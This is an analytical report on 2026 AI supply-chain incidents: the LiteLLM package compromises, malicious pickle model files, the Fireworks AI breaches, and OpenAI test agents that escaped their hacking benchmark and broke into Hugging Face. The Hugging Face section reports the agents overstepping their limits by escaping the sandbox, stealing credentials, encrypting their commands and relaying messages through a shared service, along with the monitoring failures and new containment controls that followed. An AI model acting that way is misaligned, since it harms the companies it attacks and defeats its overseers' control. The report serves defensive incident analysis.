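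According to Sonatype, the Lightning malware also published infected versions of packages. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on a developer's machine steals the keys for the packages the developer maintains, and the attackers use those keys to infect the packages and reach more developers. TeamPCP's campaign had reached Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and Checkmarx before it got to LiteLLM, according to Datadog Security Labs. Three days later it reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

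### What a hash check can and cannot block

The usual advice to companies is to pin their dependencies, which means naming an exact version of each one. A lock file also records a hash for every package in the dependency tree. The installer then computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one.

Suppose a company made its lock file shortly before the March attack, and the file lists LiteLLM 1.82.6 with its hash. When the company's servers rebuild their software during the attack, they install the clean version, 1.82.6, because the lock file does not allow 1.82.8. If an attacker had broken into the company's local package store and put malicious code in a file labelled 1.82.6, the hash would not match and the installation would stop.

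Suppose a second company updated its lock file at 11:00 that morning. Its tool picked the newest version, 1.82.8, and recorded the malicious file's hash. Every later installation from that lock file would pass the check, because a hash check detects only whether a file has changed, not whether the original was safe. This could continue after PyPI had removed 1.82.8 if the company's own store still held a copy.

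Pinning dependencies still works well against attacks like this one. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies and was unaffected in March. But a lock file protects only the company that uses it. When that company publishes a library, its customers' installers ignore the lock file and select dependency versions separately.

Waiting a few days before installing anything new would have protected the second company. PyPI recommends this delay, called a dependency cooldown, and gives three days as an example. The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases were all gone within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to run a vulnerability scanner alongside it and let those fixes through. Security researchers regularly scan new uploads, and a cooldown gives them time to report what they find, so detection depends less on someone installing a bad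 release and noticing its effects, as FutureSearch did by accident.

### The October 2026 compromise

After March, LiteLLM adopted most of the stronger defences that security engineers recommend, but its release pipeline still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. By then it had moved to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system in which the build platform proves its identity for each release and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent key to steal. It had also signed its container images so customers could confirm who released them. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it had limited publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office.

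The cause was a configuration file that the company had accidentally put in a public repository on 27 May. It contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Wang (2026) recounts in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker used the token to run jobs that collected more tokens, including those of two engineers.

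The attacker first tried to alter the release system through the normal approval process, but the approval rules were too strict. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. With tokens from several accounts, the attacker could start the release as one person and approve it as another. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the laptop rule anyway.

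The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the official container images for about two and a half hours. Customers whom pinning had protected in March were therefore exposed this time if they fetched the latest image. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use, which fits the LLMjacking pattern. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

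FutureSearch's claim after the March attack that Trusted Publishers "would have prevented this" was too confident even at the time. LiteLLM was using CircleCI, which was not on PyPI's list of supported build platforms in April, and the compromised scanner was already running inside the pipeline. A short-lived credential stops a thief from publishing later from somewhere else, but does little against someone who controls the pipeline that receives it.

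Signing failed for a similar reason. The pipeline signed the malicious release as it signed every other one, so the signature correctly showed where the release came from. A provenance record, which is a signed account of the source code and process that produced a file, would have been more useful. The record for the October container image named a repository under "Berri-AI", with a hyphen, instead of the real "BerriAI". A customer who compared that name with the expected one before installing would have caught the attack. But few customers are likely to check, and an attacker with the owner's rights could perhaps have put the code in the real repository, at a greater risk of discovery.

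Customers also need to know what they have installed. A software bill of materials lists every component in a product and its version, so a company that keeps one can find out in minutes whether it ships LiteLLM 1.107.0. The list doesn't prevent anyone from installing a malicious version, and because it usually describes the finished product, it omits the scanners in a build pipeline and the plug-ins a developer's editor downloads. It also helps only once someone has identified the bad version. The Python advisory database's record of the Lightning compromise is dated 29 June, two months after the maintainers' own advisory, though other databases may have listed it sooner.

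### Model files that run code

Some model-file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a file is opened. PyTorch has long used pickle to save models. A pickle file stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These can include calls to other functions, so whoever makes the file can have it run commands on the computer that loads it. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that did this, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Some datasets can also run code, which mattered in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

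Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, removes the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program that loads the file copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The format cannot show whether someone trained the model to misbehave, and it does not cover the other files in a model's folder. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite research on configuration files that cause code to run during loading even though the model file is unaltered.

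In their own study, they checked whether anyone uses the models that scanners have flagged. They searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. The database covers models with dangerous loading code, hidden changes to the model's structure or unsafe operations at run time. The search found more than 21,000 references across over 5,000 projects, and 3,757 of the models, or 22%, appeared in at least one project. The models were also used in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face, and other developers had built 419 models from them. One sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads accounted for 594 of the GitHub references.

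To see how developers loaded these models, Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and used an algorithm to find recurring patterns. In these patterns, the program passed the model's name to a loading function either directly or through a variable, another function or a condition. None of the patterns included a check on where a model came from or a step to make it safe to load. Developers "frequently" switched off security settings or relied on permissive defaults.

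The 21,000 references are worrying, but they are better read as places where harm is possible than as infections. An algorithm that searches for common patterns will miss checks that only a few careful projects make, and it cannot detect checks that a company runs outside the Python code. A reference in a program also doesn't prove that anybody ran the program. A Hugging Face page can offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, so some of these programs may load the safe file.

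Scanning the files offers only partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can disguise malicious pickle files so that PickleScan, a widely used scanner, misses them. They also found that flagged models ended up in thousands of projects despite a public warning. A loading library that refused pickle files unless the developer explicitly allowed them would probably protect users better, for the same reason that requiring a token protects Ray better than a warning in its documentation.

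### Four gaps in the checks for models

Replacing pickle would bring model files up to roughly the standard of other data files, but Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that would remain. One is the difficulty of reproducing a training run, which they call the verifiability gap.

The versioning gap concerns parts that work only with each other. An adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model for a particular task, works only with one base model, and a search index works only with the model that built it. Python package installers do not track either dependency. A company that sells access to a model can also change the model without the customer installing anything.

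They use the term "observability gap" to mean that AI systems tend to get worse without crashing. In one test they cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Ordinary monitoring measures speed and error messages, so it could easily miss such a change or fail to find its cause.

Traceability is a problem because a single model may descend from several others and from datasets owned by different organisations, and the main frameworks for provenance records, SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent that ancestry. Nguyen and colleagues faced this problem when they traced the 419 derived models. They relied on Hugging Face labels that name a model's parent, so their count would miss any derived model without the label.

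The LiteLLM attack is one of Cesarano and Monperrus's examples of the same underlying condition, but it fits less well than the others. LiteLLM is ordinary software, and lock files, cooldowns and separate build environments already existed for it. Closing all four gaps would not have stopped the March attackers from reading a key that the company had left accessible to a scanner.

### What maintainers can be expected to do

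LiteLLM's maintainers at least had a company supporting them. After March they brought in Google's Mandiant team and the security firm Veria Labs, deleted about 6,000 old branches from their repository and advertised for security staff. In October they still took almost an hour longer to remove the container images than the PyPI package, because they had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

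Many of the packages in a large dependency tree come from volunteers who could not do most of this. Some protections take time but no money. PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, and Trusted Publishers and the workflow checker Zizmor are free. But a volunteer has no colleague to approve a release and nobody on call at night, and the companies that depend on the package usually have no contract that lets them demand either. EU law treats unpaid maintainers differently from companies that sell software.

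The registries could make up for some of this, but their resources are limited too. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. The two staff members who wrote its incident report hold security posts funded by Alpha-Omega, an outside grant programme, and the report ends with an appeal for donations. Reports from trusted researchers now trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI dealt with Telnyx this way, but the malicious Telnyx release still stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's.

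Most of the remaining work therefore falls to the companies that install the packages. Without the maintainer's help, they can keep lock files, delay new releases, load models from safetensors and run installations on machines that hold no valuable keys. A company that installed one of the malicious versions also has to replace every credential the affected machine could reach. LiteLLM's uncancelled key remained usable for more than four months before anyone exploited it.

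## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent finds and exploits software flaws, and Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the answers. Hugging Face has less choice about which files its machines open than a company has about which packages it installs. Anyone can upload a dataset to its hub, and its machines then open the files so that visitors can preview and search them.

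Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprints the reconstruction's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

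### From one dataset to several clusters

The intrusion began on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded datasets. A dataset can include a configuration file that tells Hugging Face's loading program how to read it. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in that program. One flaw made the worker return local files, including the secrets and tokens it used to reach other systems. The other made the worker run text from the configuration file as code. Hugging Face first described both flaws as ways to run code, but the later timeline clarified that the first only exposed files, as the security company Elastic notes.

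The code ran inside a container, and the agents soon gained access to the node, the machine hosting it. There they collected cloud and cluster credentials, which let them into several internal clusters over a weekend. They also reached the company's internal network and the system that stores its source code. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) repeats OpenAI's later report that the agents had run code on 41 workers, taken full control of a node, gained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster and copied four private code repositories.

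Customers lost less than that list suggests. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. That check was important because someone who can change the company's source code might also be able to change what it distributes. The loss was probably small more because of what the agents were looking for than because of limits on their access. An extortion gang with the same credentials would have had reason to copy much more.

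### Why a hub has to treat a dataset as hostile code

Besides text or numbers, a dataset may include a script for loading it, a configuration that software interprets, or references to other files. The security company Rapid7 writes that such research materials "often behave like executable code." Safer formats solve part of the problem, as safetensors does for model weights. But any program that reads complicated files from strangers is likely to have a flaw that lets a malicious file take control of it. A hub should therefore expect intruders to occasionally take over a worker that processes these files, and should limit that worker's access so that they gain little else.

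Using a separate worker for each dataset would have limited what the intruder could reach by moving from the container to the node. If each dataset gets its own small virtual machine, with its own operating system, and the hub destroys that machine afterwards, an intruder who breaks out of the container finds nobody else's data there. Virtual machines cost more and start more slowly than containers, which adds up for a service that processes uploads all day. A cheaper measure is to keep the workers in their own cluster, with no network route to the company's other systems.

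The damage spread much further because the agents could use credentials they found on the workers to reach cloud accounts and other clusters. A worker that prepares a preview only needs to read one dataset and save one result. If its token had allowed only that and had expired within minutes, the agents would have gained very little from the first flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the agents' later progress to exposed service credentials and recommends short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible.

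Limits on outbound traffic would have helped only partly. The agents sent the results of their commands back through Hugging Face's own API and through datasets they had created on the hub, so a rule that blocked the public internet but allowed the company's own services would have let those messages through. To close that route, Hugging Face would also have had to stop workers from writing to datasets that outsiders could read. Blocking other destinations would still have made it harder to download tools or copy large amounts of data elsewhere.

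Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters.

### Detection, and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and the company says a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. SANS, which trains security staff, describes low-confidence probes that were each below the threshold for escalation. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals but then failed to alert the team on call. The agents were inside the company's systems from Saturday to Monday. After one of the repairs, a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which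 is consistent with Tech Trenches' account.

The responders then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They used language models to rebuild the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. SANS adds that the log was full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that resembled malicious software, so an investigator who believed every entry could have spent time on attacks that never happened. Hugging Face says the work took hours and estimates that it would otherwise have taken days.

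The responders first submitted real attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. Running it locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

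The choice of a Chinese model received more attention than the break-in, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), because many people in Silicon Valley and Washington were already worried about China's progress in AI. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* points to the irony that people had expected attackers to use open-weight models and defenders to use closed ones.

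Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. It said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Such programmes may prevent some refusals, but responders who use them still have to send attack data to another company. SANS also prefers a tested model to an exception process. The advice is hard for small firms to follow because few of them own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. They may have to arrange help from an outside response firm in advance.

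### Matching the dates and the counts

Accounts of the attack put its length at between two and a half and five days, mostly because they measure from different events. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counts five days, including the agents' preparations on other companies' machines. Hugging Face counts about two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, in a passage quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The times in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August reconcile the two figures.

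| Time (UTC), July 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face worker first gives up internal data | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents first run a command on a worker | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face |
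| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection | OpenAI |

A little under 58 hours passed between the first leak on 11 July and the last recovered action. Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but that is the date of the announcement, which said Hugging Face had responded earlier in the week.

The first announcement gave the number of events as "more than 17,000". The later timeline lists about 17,600 actions, and Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack gives an exact total of 17,613. The company grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same total. They include 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face, so at most about 12,700 took place during the intrusion itself.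 The counts cover only the actions the company could recover, partly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine.

The two companies' accounts also differed on how the agents got in. In late July The Hacker News pointed out that OpenAI had described stolen credentials and unknown flaws, and Hugging Face a malicious dataset, but neither had explained how these fitted together. OpenAI's August report mostly settles the matter. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and combined them with flaws in the service that processed datasets. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that corrections to the public account are not a sign of failure, provided that organisations date them. That seems right, since getting every detail correct would have delayed Hugging Face's warning to users by weeks.

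### OpenAI's late discovery and its new controls

OpenAI had opportunities to stop its agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal package service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

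The company learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the intrusion, so both companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

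Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June warnings, so public information about them comes mainly from OpenAI.

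On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. At first it also cut off all outbound traffic from the test machines, and it later removed the package service from the research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack, an internal research prototype.

In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that agents will take over some test machines. It now requires high-risk work to run in virtual machines and prohibits that work from reaching the internet through an intermediate service. Separate network rules apply around the virtual machine and around the cluster, so that breaking one set does not disable the other. Unlike in its 2024 rules, OpenAI now treats even approved destinations as possible ways out, so it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that test machines can still reach.

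OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building tools to halt a type of test across the whole company. It will regularly have its own models attack the research environment to find controls that have stopped working after an unrelated change. People who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whether this rule would have stopped the agents in June depends on how OpenAI would have graded the alert. The responders understood fairly well what the agents were doing, and the person advising them still judged it acceptable. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who has the authority to stop a test. Parts of the plan, including the shutdown tools, were still in development when OpenAI published the report.

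### An ordinary failure or a changed threat

Horatau, a security engineer, considers the incident a failure to separate systems. OpenAI gave each test its own container but let all of them reach the same package service, which was connected to the internet and accepted the same login from many tests. The agents could therefore leave messages for one another there without exploiting anything. Browser makers have assumed for decades that attackers will eventually escape the sandbox that encloses untrusted code, so they add further barriers to contain the damage. Horatau argues that much of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability came from the models and a badly designed environment together. He also points out that the clean-up after the first compromise left behind material that let other agents repeat it on 19 July.

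OpenAI agrees that narrow permissions, separation and strong authentication are as important as ever, but it also says organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by its operators' attention. Agents can share discoveries and combine small weaknesses that look harmless when a security team assesses them one at a time. OpenAI has an interest in this reading, because an unprecedented threat would excuse the incident more than a shared login would. It has not blamed capability alone, however. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of security as of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developer intended.

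The evidence from Hugging Face supports a position between the two. Its investigators thought that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have found them, according to Tech Trenches. They also write, in a passage Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." On 11 July, the busiest day, the log contains an action every eleven seconds on average. A human team might have taken the same route, but it would have tried far fewer dead ends in the same time, and defenders would have had longer to notice.

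Cost is a reason to doubt that many attackers can do this yet. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), by JFrog, the maker of OpenAI's package software, puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, although it is unclear how much of the computing went into the attack rather than ordinary testing. States could afford it, and the price will probably fall as models improve.

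Horatau better explains why this incident happened. Better separation at either company would probably have prevented most of the harm, whatever the models could do. But his account is less useful for deciding how urgently other companies need to act. Many organisations have a shared login or a service account with too much access that they have meant to fix for years, and until now they could reasonably hope that nobody would bother to connect it to anything else.

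### What each party has to do

OpenAI bears the most responsibility, because it chose to run models with reduced safeguards on a test that rewards breaking into systems. A tester who does this has to build an isolated environment that suits the model's abilities, watch it continuously, stop the test when the model goes beyond its task, and tell anyone the model may have harmed. The duty also applies to companies that use AI agents to test their own defences. Sophos warns them that authorising an agent to attack one network doesn't limit where the agent goes.

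It is uncertain whether the law enforces any of this. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and compares the incident to the Morris Worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. But the Act's main offences require intentional access, and OpenAI says nobody intended what the agents did. A prosecutor would probably find carelessness easier to show than intent.

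The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. JFrog says it released fixes for everyone and protected its cloud customers itself. Customers who run their own copy have to install version 7.161 or the corrected release for the version they use. JFrog argues that speed of repair now matters most in security, and says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But speed alone did not contain the agents. OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July, and from 8 July its agents exploited a different one. Customers therefore need barriers around such software even when it is fully updated.

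Customers also need to know what to look for. In late July The Hacker News reported that JFrog had not said how many flaws the agents used, what their CVE numbers were, or whether anyone had exploited them elsewhere. Willison counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes, but these may not be the same flaws the agents used. OpenAI's August report identified some of the flaws the agents used. With a clear list at the start, a company running its own Artifactory could have searched its logs for signs of earlier attacks as well as installing the update.

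Hugging Face could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking, but it was responsible for how far they got once they had taken over a worker through a dataset. It can also protect users from their own mistakes. On 10 July the agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the hub, each with permission to upload files. Because a hub's tokens have a known format, the hub can search public uploads for them and cancel any it finds.

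The owners of exposed credentials played a smaller part, though the agents repeatedly relied on those credentials. OpenAI found that during the incident its agents had used them to enter four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The relay was a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Like the open Ray dashboards, it required no login, and the agents took control of it without compromising Modal's own platform. Its owner may not have expected that an unprotected test program could affect Hugging Face.

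Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Anyone who accidentally publishes a key has to cancel it with the service that issued it, which LiteLLM failed to do before its October breach.

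## The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies. Customers send it requests and pay by the token, so they don't have to rent accelerators or operate inference servers. Lin Qiao, who led the creation of PyTorch at Meta, co-founded the company in 2022. By July 2026 it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026). Its website, *Own your specialized intelligence*, shows the logos of Uber, Notion and Cursor among its customers.

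Customers also pay Fireworks to fine-tune models for their own work, which means training the models further on private data that the customers upload. Some do this every few hours, Qiao says in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026). Fine-tuned models produce 95% of the tokens that Fireworks serves. A provider like this therefore handles prompts and answers, training datasets, fine-tuned models, and the keys that its jobs need to reach customers' other systems. Fireworks' customers wanted to keep the material they gave it private, whereas people use Hugging Face largely to share files.

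### The two breaches

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and read their environment variables. These are settings that a program uses when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intrusion involved a limited number of accounts and that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic.

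On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Fireworks leases its computing capacity, according to Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, so it depends on suppliers like this one. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), citing a bulletin that Fireworks updated on 9 November, reports that the attackers went through the cloud company to reach the development machines on 24 October. They ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, cites an unnamed source who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

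The November update also changed what Fireworks had said about the breach found on 6 October. The company now said those intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). Investigators from Palo Alto Networks had linked that breach to a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking. Fireworks did not say who was behind the 24 October attack.

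The original assurance circulated for too long. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported it on 7 November, although Uber had established by 13 October that the intruders had read its drivers' personal data. The bulletin therefore seems to have been wrong for almost four weeks. Fireworks may not have known what Uber had found, but it knew by 6 November that the later breach might have exposed real customer records, because it told Notion so that day.

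### Whether the thieves took model weights

Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) and Inc. Russia both list model weights among the stolen data. TechRadar and Bloomberg instead use Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models". The Chinese outlet DoNews, in a one-line summary on its page *FireworksAI*, describes unfinished model weights and fragments of datasets. A model consists almost entirely of its weights, so these reports probably describe the same loss in different words. The thieves stole weights belonging to only some customers.

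"Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that the thieves copied only some of the files. Either would make the models less useful to them. The theft didn't expose any leading developer's secret model, since Fireworks mostly starts from models that anyone can download and the private part was the customer's adaptation. A thief with a complete copy of an adapter could add it to the free base model and have roughly what the customer paid for. In July Qiao had told Observer that a company's data protects it from competitors "because it cannot be copied."

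### What Uber, Notion and Cursor lost

Uber had given Fireworks access to data that included drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. It is unclear what Uber wanted a model to do with this data. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that intruders had used its internal credentials to enter Uber's account, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*. (Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* gives this as the date of the hack.) Uber cut its data connections immediately and confirmed the loss four days later. Notices in three states covered 7,870 people, but Uber later gave a total of 149,346 in an Oregon filing, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Uber offered the drivers free credit monitoring and said it had found no misuse of the data.

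Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to answer some of its users' requests with open-weight models. It also used Fireworks to sort users' AI chats by type for Insights, a feature that shows a company how its staff use AI. The attackers took chat transcripts connected with Insights. They got the transcripts through the development systems they had reached on 24 October, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*.

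UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, when the loss appeared to involve only synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have real records, and on 8 November the two companies had a confirmed list. The attackers took transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents. Most of the records had no author's name or workspace number, but they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in.

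Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX, used Fireworks to train and run models. Cursor stored records of coding sessions and gave Fireworks a read-only key to them. Attackers stole the key from Fireworks and copied the records, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). Most of the records dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that stops Cursor from training on their work. Some contained working credentials, which the attackers used to enter several online services that Cursor's staff relied on. From those services they took source code that was not in live use, some support data, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

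Cursor noticed the unusual activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew about. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that by then the attackers had another credential, which allowed them to publish extensions. On 29 October they used it to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it looked like an ordinary update. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. The extension tried to give the attackers permanent remote access to each developer's computer, but on many machines this failed because it needed administrator rights or a service that was switched off. The extension also sent the attackers the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like keys.

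Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security firm Phorion found the poisoned extension on Open VSX, a public marketplace that several code editors use. Cursor later said the attackers had altered only Cursor's own copy and that Open VSX was unaffected. If so, developers who used other editors were not at risk. Users could hardly have spotted the problem, because the extension had Anthropic's name on it and came from the editor's built-in marketplace.

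### How long the warnings took

Fireworks warned Uber three days after it discovered the intrusion, but took nine days to give Notion even a partly wrong warning.

| Customer | Fireworks finds the breach | Fireworks warns the customer | The customer tells the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 6 October | 9 October (3 days) | 10 November (35 days) |
| Notion | 24 October | 2 November, test data only (9 days); 6 November, possibly real data (13 days) | From 9 November (16 days) |
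| Cursor | Not public which breach exposed the key | Not public | 30 October, about the extension only |

Cursor published its first notice a day after the extension appeared. According to CNA's summary in *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, that notice covered the extension but did not mention Fireworks. Cursor published the full story on 13 November. If the key leaked in the breach of 6 October, Fireworks had 23 days to get it cancelled before the extension appeared, or five days if it leaked on 24 October.

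Wiz's research on other stolen keys suggests how much a few days' delay in warning customers can matter. Wiz followed two companies whose keys leaked through one of at least 14 developer platforms, including Fireworks, that reported incidents in October and early November. In both cases somebody tested the key within 30 minutes, faster than any supplier could realistically send a warning. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. One key was then used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours and the other for about 1.7 million in 13 hours, which together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. A warning after three days would have given both companies time to cancel their keys before most of the damage, but a warning after nine days would have been too late.

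Northflank, another of the platforms, gave its customers a much broader warning after Wiz alerted it on 30 October. It told them to assume that attackers had every environment variable and to replace all their credentials. Some customers probably replaced keys that nobody had stolen, but that is less of a burden than paying for a week of somebody else's AI use. Fireworks could have sent a similar warning to its more than 10,000 customers on 6 October, when it already knew that the intruder was reading secrets.

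Working out which documents were stolen and whom they concern does take longer. Investigators were also scarce that month. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes an Israeli firm that turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Palo Alto Networks reported a severe shortage of capacity across the industry. Nobody has said that the shortage slowed the Fireworks investigation, and it wouldn't explain why the early warning to Notion took nine days. Notion acted within hours even though it believed only test data was involved.

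Uber itself was responsible for most of its 35 days. It knew on 13 October that intruders had accessed drivers' data, but its letters are dated four weeks later. Identifying nearly 150,000 people and preparing notices for several states takes work, but a general warning in the meantime could have helped drivers.

### Who controlled each weak point

| Weak point | Who controlled it | Who could see the misuse | Who could have limited the damage |
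|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's systems | The cloud company | The cloud company; Fireworks, on its own machines | Fireworks, by keeping customer data out of reach of development machines |
| Fireworks' internal credentials | Fireworks | Fireworks | Fireworks, with narrower permissions; customers, by storing less |
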